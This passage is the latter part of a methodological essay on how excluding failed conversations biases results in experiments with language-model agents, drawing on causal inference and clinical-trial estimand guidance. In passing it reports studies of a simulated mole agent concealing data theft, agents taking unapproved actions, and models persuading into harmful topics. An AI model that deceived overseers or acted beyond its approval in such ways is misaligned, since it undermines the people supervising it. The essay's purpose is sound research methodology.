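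They then repeated the comparison among participants who placed themselves within one point of Eid on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. In this group, the same sentence appeared to raise support by a highly significant 0.257. This happened because mentioning Trump made Eid seem almost a full point more conservative, so the participants who felt close to Eid after reading it were more conservative themselves (4.6 on average, against 3.7 in the other arm). The arms had been balanced on participants' own views, which were reported before the experiment began, but selecting people by something the treatment had changed undid that balance.

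The closest parallel to failed conversations may be a study in which some outcomes don't exist. White, Nathan and Faller emailed American election officials to ask how to vote, signing each email with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 64.8% of the Latino emails and 70.5% of the others. The team then compared how friendly the answers were, which left out the officials who hadn't answered. Coppock's (2018) reanalysis, *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, sorts the officials into four types: those who would answer either name, only the Latino name, only the white name, or neither. An effect on friendliness exists only for the first type, because the others would leave at least one of the names unanswered, and an answer that is never sent has no friendliness to compare.

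The counterpart in conversation experiments is the *always-valid group*, the conversations that would have been valid under every condition compared. An analyst can't directly identify these conversations. In the heated and calm example, each planned conversation ran under only one prompt, so the analyst can't tell which of A's 80 valid conversations would also have been valid under B.

Among the officials who answered, replies to Latino names were friendly 3.5 points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Coppock counted a missing reply as not friendly, the gap grew to 6 points and became significant. The second number also includes the officials' tendency to ignore Latino names, so the 2.5-point difference isn't necessarily the error in the first estimate. Coppock's third estimate measures friendliness more directly. The original team had matched officials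 in pairs, and in the 719 pairs where both had answered, the gap was about 5.5 points. But that estimate assumes that both members of each pair would have answered either name, which nobody can check. Coppock also found that researchers had made the mistake of comparing only those who answered in seven of 20 experiments on legislators and nine of 29 on employers.

Exclusion can also create false support for a hypothesis. In *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (Varaine, 2022), people read an invented news story about an economy that was either declining or prospering. They then had to say which kind of economy the story described. This was a *manipulation check*, a question that tests whether subjects took in the treatment. Their answers reflected what they already believed about the economy, so pessimists were presumably more likely to pass after the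 story of decline, and optimists after the story of prosperity. Dropping everyone who failed therefore meant comparing a group with more pessimists to a group with more optimists, and the result supported a hypothesis that Varaine considers likely to be false.

The same thing could happen in an experiment with agents if the exclusion rule required them to stay in character. A judge model might mark a conversation as failed because a guard assigned an abusive personality was kind to the prisoner. If such conversations were dropped, the only guards left with that personality would be those that behaved abusively, and the personality would seem to have a stronger effect than it does.

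### Why equal failure rates are not enough

Excluding failed conversations can distort a comparison even when both conditions lose the same share of them. The heated and calm example shows this, and Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove the general point with a simpler case. It has three groups of equal size, and the treatment people receive has no effect on their outcome. People in the first group always have outcome 1 and pass the check only under treatment 2. People in the second always have outcome 0 and pass only under treatment 1. People in the third always have outcome 0 and pass under either treatment. A third of the subjects therefore fail under each treatment. After the exclusions, the average outcome is 0 under treatment 1 and one half under treatment 2.

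Aronow and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they repeated a survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino. In the original study, Americans read about a planned strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory and said whether they would approve of using nuclear weapons. The stories gave a nuclear strike a 90% chance of success, and a conventional strike a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. The original team dropped everyone who couldn't say afterwards how the two strikes' chances compared. Aronow and colleagues asked 2,733 people the same questions but kept the answers of those who got that comparison wrong.

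The failure rates at the two extremes were close, at 6.4% when the weapons were equally effective and 7.5% when the conventional strike had a 45% chance. But women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first case and 63.7% in the second. If the subjects were spread evenly over the survey's five treatments, the shares of women are each based on only about 35 to 40 people, but a gap this wide is still unlikely to be chance. The two groups also differed in party, religion, region and race.

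Excluding people from this survey made the original finding look weaker than it was. The original team reported majority support for a nuclear strike only when the conventional strike had a 45% chance of success. With everyone included, support was practically the same when that chance was 70%. Many of the excluded people had read that nuclear weapons had a moderate advantage and thought it was a large one, but their approval of a nuclear strike was still a genuine response to the story.

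Equal failure rates would be reassuring if the treatment could only cause failures or only prevent them. In *Selection, corners, hurdles, and 'conditional on' estimates*, Reinstein works through a 2009 paper by the economist David Lee on a job-training programme, in which only people with jobs had wages to compare. Lee showed that if the programme can help people into work but never keep them out of it, equal employment rates mean that the same people would work in either arm, so the selection bias disappears. Without that assumption, each arm could lose different people even if the rates were equal.

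In the heated and calm example, the assumption is false. Switching from prompt A to prompt B prevents ten calm conversations from failing and causes at least ten heated ones to fail, and the two changes cancel in the total. An analyst who relies on equal failure rates has to argue that a condition that prevents some failures never causes others. That is hard to believe of a personality, since it can make an agent stick to its role more firmly in one conversation and make it more likely to refuse in another.

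These four studies show that the bias occurs in practice. Their numbers don't carry over to language models, but the algebra does, and experiments with language models often have much higher failure rates than the 6% or 7% in the nuclear survey. In simulations of treatments with no effect, Aronow and colleagues found that the bias from dropping subjects tended to grow with the failure rate, even when both arms failed equally often.

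### When dropping is harmless

Dropping cases does not bias the comparison between conditions if the check comes before conditions are assigned. For example, survey researchers can ask a question that tests attention, remove those who get it wrong, and only then assign the treatment. The result then describes only attentive people.

This is harder to arrange with language models, because the system prompt applies from the first message and there is little about a conversation to screen before then. An experimenter can screen topics, models and prewritten openings in advance. They could also run the first few messages under a neutral prompt, discard the conversations that have already broken down, and assign personalities at random to the rest. Conversations that fail later would still be a problem.

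Dropping is also harmless if the condition cannot affect which conversations pass, so that V(1) and V(0) are equal for every planned conversation. A power cut that wipes out an afternoon's runs would qualify, provided that the software ran the conditions in random order. Role switching almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because a different prompt changes every message the model samples, including the one where it would have switched roles. If the condition doesn't affect failure, failure rates will differ between conditions only by chance, so a clear difference refutes this assumption. The absence of a difference doesn't confirm it, as the nuclear survey shows.

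A condition can also change how many conversations fail without changing which sort fail. Suppose that prompt A loses ten heated and ten calm conversations, as before, and prompt B loses 25 of each because of a formatting bug that occurs regardless of content. The failure rates are 20% and 50%, yet harm among valid conversations is 45% under both. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events* proves a similar result. Researchers can learn certain effects among the selected cases without measuring the shared causes of selection and outcome, if the treatment affects selection through a mechanism independent of the outcome's other causes. To use this result, researchers have to know why the conversations failed, because failure counts alone can't show whether dropping those conversations biases the comparison.

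### The prison team's defence

The prison team's defence is that each model failed about equally often under either goal. This defence therefore works only if the failures are unrelated to persuasion and toxicity, or if changing the goal never causes some conversations to fail while preventing others from failing.

A conversation about yard time may break down after an early success, and one about escape after a refusal, as the Mixtral conversation did. The dropped conversations could therefore be mostly successes for yard time and mostly refusals for escape, and excluding them would have made the goal's effect look smaller than it was. For Llama3, at least, exclusion can't have created the effect, because the 53 conversations lost out of 400 are far too few to explain a gap of about 62 points between its success rates for the two goals.

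The toxicity results are more vulnerable to distortion from dropped conversations. The team concluded that the goal makes almost no difference to toxicity, but dropping different kinds of conversation for each goal could easily hide a small difference.

The team's other filter is a clearer case of post-treatment selection. Their persuasion regression covers only conversations in which the prisoner asked for its goal, and the goal strongly affected whether it asked. Llama3 prisoners succeeded in about six of 177 valid escape conversations, but they asked in only about 16, so roughly 37% of those who asked succeeded. The prisoners who asked may have been unusually bold, or their guards may have been unusually friendly.

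Counting prisoners who never ask as unsuccessful changes the headline result. Across the three models, prisoners succeeded in about 240 of 495 valid conversations about yard time and 24 of 498 about escape. On this count, the odds of success are about 19 times as high for yard time as for escape, roughly double the team's figure of 9.3. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the team's regression also adjusts for the model and the personalities. But the 9.3 figure describes only the prisoners who asked, and the goal strongly affected which prisoners did.

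## Deciding what the result should describe

The prison experiment gives two odds ratios for the effect of the goal, 9.3 among prisoners who asked and about 19 among all prisoners in valid conversations. The right one depends on what the team wanted to know.

A study's *target quantity*, or *estimand*, is the exact number it is meant to estimate. To specify it, an analyst has to state which conversations the number covers and how failures count. Many analysts settle both points by accident when they write an exclusion rule to clean up the data, compute a result from what is left, and call it the effect of the condition. They should choose the target first, because the same rule can suit one target and distort the result for another. For example, a study of how often a model would change people's minds once deployed has to count the conversations in which the model refuses to try, but a study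 of the quality of its arguments can exclude them.

Drug trials have a similar problem, since patients stop taking their pills, switch to other drugs or die. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for such trials, addressed this in its guideline E9(R1), the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The guideline calls these *intercurrent events*, meaning events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Conversation failures can have the same effects, since a loop makes the outcome hard to interpret and an early ending may leave no outcome.

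ICH wants trial planners to define the target first, then design the trial, then choose the calculation. Planners may pick another target if they can't reliably estimate the first one, but they shouldn't choose a target just because it is convenient to analyze. A full definition names the treatments, the population, the variable measured on each patient and the summary used to compare groups. For the prison experiment, one such target would compare abusive and respectful guards, both played by Llama3. It would be the difference between them in the share of all planned conversations in which the guard grants yard time before either agent leaves its role.

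ICH also separates intercurrent events from missing data. A patient stopping the drug is an intercurrent event, whereas an outcome is missing if the trial closes before anyone can measure it. By the same logic, a transcript lost in a disk crash is missing data, but a refusal is something the model did. An analyst who drops both as "failed" is therefore discarding some of the behavior the experiment observed.

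### Five ways to count a breakdown

ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each has a counterpart for failed conversations.

| What the analyst does | Question it answers | ICH's name for the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores whatever happened | What difference does the condition make, breakdowns included? | Treatment policy |
| Counts a breakdown as an outcome, such as "not persuaded" | How often does the condition lead to success in a conversation that works? | Composite variable |
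| Scores only the turns before the breakdown | What happens while the agents keep to their roles? | While on treatment |
| Estimates the outcome without the breakdown | What would the condition do if agents didn't break down? | Hypothetical |
| Compares only the always-valid group | What does the condition do to conversations that hold up under every condition? | Principal stratum |

A prisoner agent might win its yard time in its second message and start speaking as the guard in its eighth. The conversation is a success if the analyst scores whatever happened, or only the turns before the breakdown, but not if breakdowns count as "not persuaded". Without the breakdown, it would almost certainly have been a success, since the guard had already agreed. Whether it belongs to the always-valid group depends on whether the same planned conversation would have avoided a breakdown with a different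 guard, which nobody observed.

**Scoring whatever happened.** The target is E[Y(1) − Y(0)] over all planned conversations. Random assignment made the full arms comparable, so the difference between their average scores is an unbiased estimate. ICH suggests falling back on this kind of target when planners can't reliably estimate the one that interests them more.

Scoring every transcript requires an outcome for every conversation, though, and ICH points out that this strategy can't handle events such as death, after which there is nothing to measure. It also counts junk, such as forty identical goodbyes at the end of a hostile exchange, which lower that exchange's share of toxic messages. If conversations in both arms end in the same loop, the arms will look more alike than they did before the loop began. ICH raises this problem for trials that aim to show that two drugs work equally well,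 because patients who have stopped taking either drug may respond similarly. The prison team's conclusion that the goal hardly affects toxicity is the same type of claim, so scoring every transcript would not be a cautious choice there. Reporting each arm's failure rate next to the result would at least let readers see how much of it comes from broken conversations.

Researchers can also count a breakdown as a failure, so that only successes in valid conversations count and the target becomes E[Y(1)V(1)] − E[Y(0)V(0)]. This also uses every conversation in both arms, but it combines persuasiveness with reliability. Suppose two prompts each succeed in half of their valid conversations, but one loses 10% of its conversations and the other 40%. Their success rates are then 45% and 30%. That difference is useful to a company choosing between the prompts, but it would mislead a psychologist studying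 which prompt produces better arguments.

ICH recommends this approach for events that are informative about the outcome, such as a patient giving up a drug because of its side effects. A persuader's refusal fits this description because the persuader has failed to persuade. But if the target starts talking like the persuader, that reveals little about how persuasive the persuader was. When the outcome is harm, there is often no sensible value to assign to a failed conversation. Counting breakdowns as harmless, for example, would make a persona look completely safe if it caused every conversation to break down.

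**Scoring only the turns before the breakdown** keeps the usable part of each transcript, but longer conversations offer more chances for something to happen. Suppose a prisoner has a 5% chance of success with each message, whatever the guard's personality. If conversations with a respectful guard break down after twelve of the prisoner's messages and those with an abusive guard after four, the success rates will be 46% and 19%, even though the guard's personality changed only the length of the conversation. ICH asks for particular care when the timing of the event differs between treatments, and for trials to report that timing. The start of a breakdown is also hard to locate, because an agent may have been drifting for several turns before the message that a reader marks as the first fault.

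Many researchers probably want to estimate the outcome without the breakdown, since they regard role switching as a nuisance that better software would remove. But "without the breakdown" is vague. ICH gives the example of a patient not taking extra medication, which could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. Similarly, an agent might have kept its role because the software relabelled the history properly, because the reply format made it state its role, or because a stronger model was playing the part. These are different experiments and could have different results. ICH considers the effect "if everyone had been able to continue" poorly defined until someone specifies the conditions under which they would have continued.

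Researchers working with language models have an advantage over doctors because they can often create the hypothetical situation and run it. In the SPASM experiment, for example, human annotators found no role switches once the history was rewritten from each agent's viewpoint. Rerunning an experiment with such a fix shows directly what happens without the failure, though only in the repaired setup. Regenerating the faulty message until it passes takes less effort but can distort the result. If an abusive guard's harshest replies are the most likely to turn into a full scene with two speakers, regeneration will replace them with milder ones.

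Some hypothetical questions aren't worth pursuing. For example, if a model refuses to play a merciless guard because of its safety training, asking what it would have said if it had been willing is effectively asking about a different model.

**Comparing only the always-valid group** means estimating E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V(1)=V(0)=1], the average effect among conversations that would be valid under either condition. In drug trials, the corresponding group is patients who would complete the trial on either drug, and ICH warns against substituting those who completed it on the drug they were assigned. A valid-only analysis makes the same substitution with conversations.

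Because nobody can list the members of the always-valid group, any estimate for it must either rely on assumptions or be given as a range. The group may also be small and unusual. Only 9.5% of Mistral2's prison conversations were valid, so in a comparison of Mistral2 with any other model, the always-valid group can't exceed 9.5% of the planned conversations. Adding a third condition can shrink it further.

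An analyst can treat different kinds of failure differently, and ICH expects trials to mix strategies. A persuasion study might rerun conversations lost to software faults, count the persuader's refusals as unsuccessful, and cut transcripts at the first role switch. This works only if someone has recorded what went wrong, which agent did it and in which message. It also helps to let broken conversations run to their planned end and store them, since an analyst can ignore extra messages but can't score ones that the software never generated.

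### What random assignment identifies

Some of these targets can be estimated from the experiment alone, and others need further assumptions. Fresh and Shin (2026) explain which are which in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* They are political scientists writing about people who talk to chatbots, but much of their argument also applies to pairs of models.

In one example, a researcher randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then asks how they feel about democratic institutions. A therapist who gets the uncivil chatbot soon calms it down. An internet troll who gets the same chatbot answers with an insult, and the exchange escalates. Only the troll has a very uncivil conversation, because of what the troll was like beforehand. Random assignment therefore identifies the effect of being assigned to the uncivil chatbot, but not the effect of having an uncivil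 conversation, because comparing uncivil conversations with civil ones would partly mean comparing trolls with therapists.

Fresh and Shin distinguish several effects that researchers tend to confuse. Randomisation identifies the effect of a condition, and the effect of an opening message if the researcher randomises the message itself. It also identifies the effect of a *policy*, the set of rules that generates the chatbot's replies, provided that the policy stays the same across conversations. A model update halfway through the study would change the policy. Identifying the effect of a feature such as civility requires more assumptions, even for a single randomised message, because a civil message may also sound more expert or less emotional.

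Validity is a feature of the finished conversation too, so random assignment in the prison experiment doesn't identify "the effect of an abusive guard in a valid conversation". It does identify the effect on any outcome that an analyst can compute for every conversation. Analysts can score whatever happened (where an outcome exists), count breakdowns as outcomes, or score the turns before the breakdown. These results may be hard to interpret, as the 46% and 19% success rates show, but they are real effects of the condition. Estimating the hypothetical and always-valid targets requires assumptions about conversations that never took place.

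The difference between people and models matters most for the effect of a single message. To estimate that effect, Fresh and Shin have to assume that the next message is effectively random once the researcher accounts for the conversation so far. They consider this assumption unlikely to hold in practice. With two models, an experimenter can make it hold by copying a conversation, assigning the next message at random in each copy, and letting the copies continue. The experimenter could test, for example, whether an insult in the guard's third message makes a breakdown more likely. The answer would apply to the histories that the experimenter copied.

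### Why persuasion and harm need different targets

Persuasion requires two parties, so a conversation in which one agent writes both sides, like the failed Mistral2 conversation, has no persuasion outcome. To keep such a conversation in a persuasion study, an analyst has to assign it an outcome by rule or estimate a quantity that doesn't require one.

A classifier can score almost any text for abuse, no matter who wrote it. If the result measures, say, the toxicity of the whole transcript, it can include nearly every conversation in both arms without an exclusion rule.

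It is harder to decide who was abusive. Campedelli and colleagues measured toxicity for the whole conversation, for the guard and for the prisoner. If their software had scored the failed Mistral2 transcript, it would have counted the scornful refusal that the prisoner agent wrote for the guard towards the prisoner's toxicity. Scoring by agent in this way measures what each model instance produced. To measure what the scene depicts, an analyst could instead split each message by character and count the refusal towards the guard's toxicity. Neither method shows how a guard agent treats a prisoner agent that writes its own lines.

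Failed conversations can also distort the team's main measure, the share of messages above the toxicity threshold. When one message contains an entire scene, a single cruel line might put the message over the threshold, or a page of pleasantries might keep it below. Scoring each line separately would make failed and valid conversations easier to compare.

Whether a study of harm should include failed transcripts depends on what the study is meant to find out. If it is meant to find out whether models produce abusive text, failed transcripts count as evidence, because a user would see that text whether or not the model had kept to its role. If it is meant to find out how a position of power changes the way one agent treats another, even a very abusive scene is poor evidence when a single agent wrote all of it.

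### The escape goal with three denominators

The prisoners' attempts to escape show how much the choice of target can matter. The counts below are reconstructed from the preprint's percentages and its table of failures, and the numbers of prisoners who asked are approximate.

| | Llama3 | Command-r | Orca2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations run | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Valid conversations | 177 | 198 | 123 |
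| Valid conversations in which the prisoner asked | 16 | 63 | 64 |
| Successes | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Success rate among all conversations | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Success rate among valid conversations | 3.4% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Success rate among prisoners who asked | 37.5% | 15.9% | 12.5% |

A different model ranks first under each denominator. Command-r leads among all conversations. Orca2 leads among valid ones because it lost 77 of its 200 conversations, which shrank its denominator far more than the others'. Llama3 leads among prisoners who asked because its prisoners hardly ever asked.

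The rate among all conversations counts a breakdown as a failure to persuade. It measures how often, out of all the times someone sets up this scenario with a given model, the conversation works and the prisoner talks its way out. The rate among valid conversations reasonably describes one model's usable transcripts, but comparing these rates between models matches none of the five targets. The rate among prisoners who asked comes closest to measuring how readily the guard gives in, though only to the unusual prisoners who raised the subject. Since the same model played both parts, a high rate could mean a persuasive prisoner or a guard that gives in easily.

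These counts are far too small to establish which model is the most persuasive. With two fewer successes, Orca2's rate among valid conversations would fall to 4.9%, below Command-r's. The 95% confidence intervals for the rates among all conversations overlap heavily, at roughly 1% to 6% for Llama3, 3% to 9% for Command-r and 2% to 8% for Orca2. Llama3's 37.5% rate is based on 16 conversations, with an interval of about 18% to 61%. Changing a few labels could move any of these rates, and the first two readers disagreed about more than a quarter of Llama3's conversations.

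The preprint mixes two of the denominators. It reports that Orca2 prisoners escaped in "8 out of 200 (6.5%)" experiments, but 8 out of 200 is 4%. The 6.5% comes from dividing 8 by the 123 valid conversations. This is an easy mistake to make when a study has several denominators and the researchers haven't settled on one.

### Outcomes that cover every run

One way to avoid the problem is to define an outcome that every run has. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) does this by scoring blank answers as zero. Models answer its 236 questions about language and literature one at a time instead of in conversation, but it shows that such a rule can change the ranking of models.

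In one part of the study, 17 models answered up to ten rewordings of each of 222 questions. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning produced no readable answer to 757 of its 2,131 prompts, or 35.5%. With these scored as zero, it got 19.3% of the available marks, compared with 27.9% for Ministral 3 14B Instruct. When Foster and colleagues left out the failures, along with 23 questions on which every attempt had failed, Reasoning moved slightly ahead, with 29.8% against 28.3%.

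Scoring missing answers as zero is appropriate for someone who wants to know what a user would receive. The other comparison is meant to show how good the answers are when they arrive, but it sets only the answers Reasoning returned against all of Instruct's answers to the same questions, so Reasoning may have scored higher because the wordings that were hardest for it dropped out. In a separate run at a different temperature setting, Reasoning returned no blanks, and human graders scored it at 29.7%, against 34.9% for Instruct. The missing answers may therefore be partly due to the setup, but removing them doesn't make Reasoning the better model.

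Scoring a failure as zero can also hide its cause. All 47 of Claude Fable 5's failures on the reworded questions came from safety filters that blocked its answers, so those zeros don't measure its knowledge of literature. Foster and colleagues also recalculated the human graders' scores using only questions that all 17 models had answered, which resembles a comparison within the always-valid group. No score changed by more than 1.3 percentage points, but only about 1% of answers in that run were blank. They note that this method discards a model's good answers to any question that another model left blank.

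FAR.AI's evaluation of persuasion avoids the problem in another way, by measuring whether a model tries to persuade instead of whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. One model is told to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and other models sort each of its messages into attempts, refusals, and replies that are neither. Because refusals are one of the results being measured, there is no reason to exclude them.

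The models in that study are now old, but their results show what excluding refusals would do. When the topic was mass murder, GPT-4o's first message was an attempt to persuade in 48% of conversations, a refusal in 38%, and neither in 14%. Excluding the refusals would raise the attempt rate to 77%. The third category is also useful because Qwen3-32b often replied to harmful topics without refusing or trying to persuade. In one case, it was supposed to promote a crime but instead described how the police investigate it. A study of persuasive success would have counted that as a weak argument.

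*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons for measuring attempts to persuade. An argument that fails with one listener may work on a more vulnerable one, and a simulated user's change of mind is an unreliable guide to what a person would do. Because the measure depends on what the persuader writes, it can still be used when the simulated user behaves oddly. It can't show how persuasive a model is, though, so using it changes the research question.

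Long conversations still cause some problems when attempts are measured. Over ten turns, the share of messages that were attempts fell as the agents wandered off the subject or began to flatter each other, so the team settled on three turns. The labels also contain errors. Human raters agreed with the evaluator on 84% of a sample that excluded outright refusals, which are easy to label. When five evaluator models judged the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics, the measured attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%.

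## Writing an exclusion rule and defending it

Analysts can drop fewer conversations if they choose an outcome that every run has, but some conversations will still leave them nothing to score. For example, a server may crash, or the agent that was supposed to be persuaded may start writing the persuader's lines. Analysts need a rule for these cases, and it is safest to write it before anyone knows how it would change the result.

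### Naming the failures and finding their causes

Writing an exclusion rule starts with a pilot, a small trial run whose conversations stay out of the final data. The analyst uses the pilot transcripts to list the ways a conversation can fail, and pairs each with a sign that another reader could check for. For example, two readers may disagree about whether a persuader "broke down", but they will usually agree on whether it wrote a message in its target's voice.

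The list should also state how much failure a conversation can contain and still be kept. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in language models, kept a round of conversation if the model missed one reply and then carried on. It excluded rounds in which repeated failures prevented the intended exchange. This rule, together with a requirement of at least one complete exchange, removed 36 of 5,300 rounds.

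Next, the analyst assigns each kind of failure to the agents or to the test setup. A good way is to ask which of the two decided the run's outcome. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, with AI assistants that run errands, such as booking a table, in a simulated world of businesses. They reran any run whose outcome the setup had decided. Some tasks started only once the assistant had emailed somebody, and a few assistants never did. The team treated this failure to email as the assistant's own behaviour and counted the errand as unfinished.

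The study did exclude those silent runs from its other measure, the share of runs in which the assistant took no unapproved action, because the trap that would have tested this never arrived. That is reasonable for five runs, but if an assistant often did nothing, the measure would describe only the runs in which it acted.

The cause of a failure often becomes clear only when someone reads the transcript. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes 30 free-text negotiations, three of which the software marked as failed. In two of those three, the agents had plainly agreed on a split, but the software missed it because the word "ACCEPT" was absent from one transcript and not on its own line in the other. Correcting these two errors raised the success rate from 90% to about 97%. The experiment's other conditions used a structured format that the software could read reliably, so leaving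 the errors in would have made free-text negotiation look worse than it was.

However, an analyst who rereads only the failures can raise the success rate but never lower it, because any false agreements among the other 27 negotiations would stay in the data. Repairing the scoring program and rerunning it on every transcript would be fairer.

### Why rerunning until success is a form of dropping

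Once the analyst knows why a conversation failed, they can keep it, rerun it or drop it. If the agents caused the failure, rerunning selects conversations in the same way as dropping does, even though it fills every gap in the data.

Suppose 40% of conversations under one prompt turn harmful. Half of the harmful ones fail, and none of the others do. Out of 100 conversations, 20 fail, which leaves 20 harmful and 60 harmless. The harm rate among valid conversations is therefore 25% instead of 40%.

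Now suppose the experimenter reruns the 20 failures. On average, 4 of the reruns are harmful and valid, 12 are harmless, and 4 fail again. If the experimenter continues until all 100 places are filled, about 25 of the final conversations will be harmful. Each attempt is a fresh draw with the same probabilities, so the attempt that finally passes is harmful with probability

P(harmful | valid) = P(harmful and valid) / P(valid) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%

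This is exactly the rate that dropping gave, but the data now appear complete.

One advantage of rerunning failed conversations is that it restores the mix of topics, provided each rerun uses the original topic. In the earlier example with heated and calm topics, prompt B looked safer because it lost only heated conversations. With those rerun, both prompts would show the correct harm rate of 45%. This works because the failed conversations in that example were as harmful as the others on the same topic. Reruns can't correct for something that happens during a conversation, such as an insult that leads to both harm and a breakdown.

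*HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) gives an example of the risk. It simulates a company of 100 employees, all played by a language model, one of whom is a mole trying to steal information. Ferrel reran two simulations in which the mole had described its strategy for staying hidden instead of carrying it out. Both were in the same condition, which had only 20 runs, so a tenth of that condition's runs were replaced with ones in which the mole stayed in character.

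A software fault is a much better reason to rerun a conversation, but rerunning can still bias the results. Longer conversations make more requests to the model, so they are more likely to crash. If a forceful persuader tends to produce long arguments, restarting its crashed conversations from the beginning will favour the short ones. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the history and repeating only the request that failed. Repeating a request that was lost in the network doesn't favour any kind of reply, but repeating one that timed out can favour short replies, because long ones time out more often.

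When a fault has altered the content of conversations, the experimenter should rerun every conversation exposed to it, including those that look normal. In the preregistered study *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had agents review and repair 465 software changes. Partway through, they found that a tool could flood an agent with text, in one case with 11.3 million characters. Some sessions crashed, while others finished normally but used far too many tokens. The team fixed the tool and reran all 67 changes that had used the old version, although only 28 directly showed the problem. Rerunning only the crashed sessions would have left those with inflated token counts in the data.

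Olieslagers and colleagues also repeated every run that the wrong server had partly handled, whether or not this had changed the outcome, and kept the originals. There were 53 reruns, all for one model. Keeping the originals let the team check the policy, and dropping every run that another server had handled any part of didn't change any of the main comparisons.

### Fixing the rule before the results

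Krishnamachari (2026) gives sensible advice on failed runs in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for student researchers in computing. Researchers should define their exclusion criteria before running the experiment, never exclude a run because of its outcome, report how many runs they excluded, and show the results with and without the excluded runs if the exclusions matter. Krishnamachari adds that a crash is often itself a result, because a method that crashes 5% of the time is worse than its average over the remaining runs suggests.

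The advice not to exclude conversations based on their outcome is necessary but not sufficient when the conversations are between agents. A rule such as "exclude role switching" can remove harmful conversations even though harm isn't part of the rule.

Rules can also depend on the outcome in ways that are easy to miss. Olieslagers and colleagues audited their simulated user and found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. They excluded a run only if the wrong answer could have affected a test that the run had failed. This rule tends to raise scores because it keeps runs that passed thanks to a wrong answer. When the team made no such exclusions, no assistant's score moved by more than 0.8 percentage points, and when they excluded every run with any such mistake, none moved by more than 2. The ranking stayed the same both times, which is better evidence than an argument that the rule was fair.

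The code-review study shows why it is useful to settle the exclusion rule in advance. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues expected agents to use fewer tokens on well-written code, as measured by CodeHealth, a quality score from 1 to 10. For each of three models, they estimated a slope, the change in the logarithm of token use per extra point of CodeHealth, which they predicted would be negative. The software stopped agents that got stuck, and the team had to decide what to do with those sessions.

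In a pilot, excluding review sessions that had been cut short changed one model's slope from −0.089 to −0.110, so the drop in tokens per point grew from about 8.5% to 10.4%. Exclusion would therefore have favoured the hypothesis. The team registered a rule to keep these sessions, reasoning that an agent that gets stuck on difficult code has still used those tokens.

In the main data, exclusion had the opposite effect. For one model, Qwen3.6, the software stopped reviews of 103 of the code changes, nearly all because the agent was stuck in a loop. Excluding these changes shrank the model's slope from −0.049 to −0.026, and the 95% confidence interval then included zero. The excluded changes had lower-quality code and a median token use 2.6 times that of the rest, so excluding them removed many of the cases that the hypothesis was about.

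The registered rule thus ended up helping the hypothesis. Readers would have had good reason to be suspicious if the team had chosen it after seeing these results, but the team fixed it before any code change had a complete result and published both versions. The overall conclusion is the same either way, because the team's criterion required negative slopes for all three models but intervals that excluded zero for only two.

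Their treatment of the repair stage is harder to defend. They excluded 28 of 1,395 runs, all because the software had stopped a looping repair agent before it finished. The study measured total tokens, and the tokens used before the stop would have given at least a lower bound for each run. The exclusions probably matter little because they affect only 2% of runs, but the reason for keeping looping reviews applies equally to looping repairs.

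### Labelling failures blind

The person who decides whether a conversation failed should not know its condition or its outcome. Someone who knows them might be more forgiving of a muddled transcript that ended as they expected. The prison team hid the conditions from the people who read the transcripts, but those people judged success and failure at the same time.

Hiding the outcome from the people who label failures is difficult when the transcript contains it. In a persuasion experiment, the software can ask the target privately for its opinion after the conversation ends and leave the answer out of what the labelers read. They may still guess the answer, so it helps to have them mark the first fault and stop reading. Shuffling the transcripts from all conditions together keeps a labeler's standards from drifting between one condition and the next.

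Some exclusion rules can be applied without reading the transcripts. Ferrel required each simulation to reach its hundredth time step with at least 9,500 recorded events, compared with about 9,950 in a normal run. Four of the 100 runs fell short because of infrastructure failures, and Ferrel marked a fifth invalid because its script had dismissed the mole from the company before the measurements began. A rule should require only the part of a run that the outcome depends on. Ferrel's measurements ended at step 60, which all four short runs had passed, so Ferrel could still use their data.

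A minimum length is safe here because the agents couldn't end the simulation themselves. If conversations stopped as soon as the target agreed, a minimum length would exclude the quickest successes.

*HBEE* also had a filter that depended on judgement. In 40 runs, the mole had instructions to be discreet. Ferrel rated five of its messages from each run on a scale from 1 to 5 and excluded the 23 runs that averaged below 3.5 from one of the primary analyses. That analysis tested whether the instructions changed the mole's position in a ranking of suspects by fewer than five places. In one of the two comparisons, the average shift was 6.0 places among the eight remaining pairs of runs and 4.6 among all 20 pairs, so the filter changed the verdict.

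Ferrel registered this filter in advance and reports both results, but it was still a poor rule. It selected moles by how well they followed the instructions that the study was testing, which is much like dropping people who fail a manipulation check. One person did all the rating. The scenario also forced every agent to write in a fixed format from step 50 onwards, which hid any discretion the mole might have shown, so the filter was partly measuring the setup.

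### Publishing the counts

The published counts should start from the number of conversations planned and account for all of them, separately for each condition. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how models give way under pressure, does this for each model. It planned 2,600 conversations for each of eight models and kept 18,631 of the 20,800 in its main analysis. A table lists how many conversations were excluded for each reason and how many remained, and the numbers add up to the planned total. For an experiment with assigned personalities, the table would also need a row for each personality and a column for reruns. Readers can also use these counts to test whether failures were more common in some conditions than in others.

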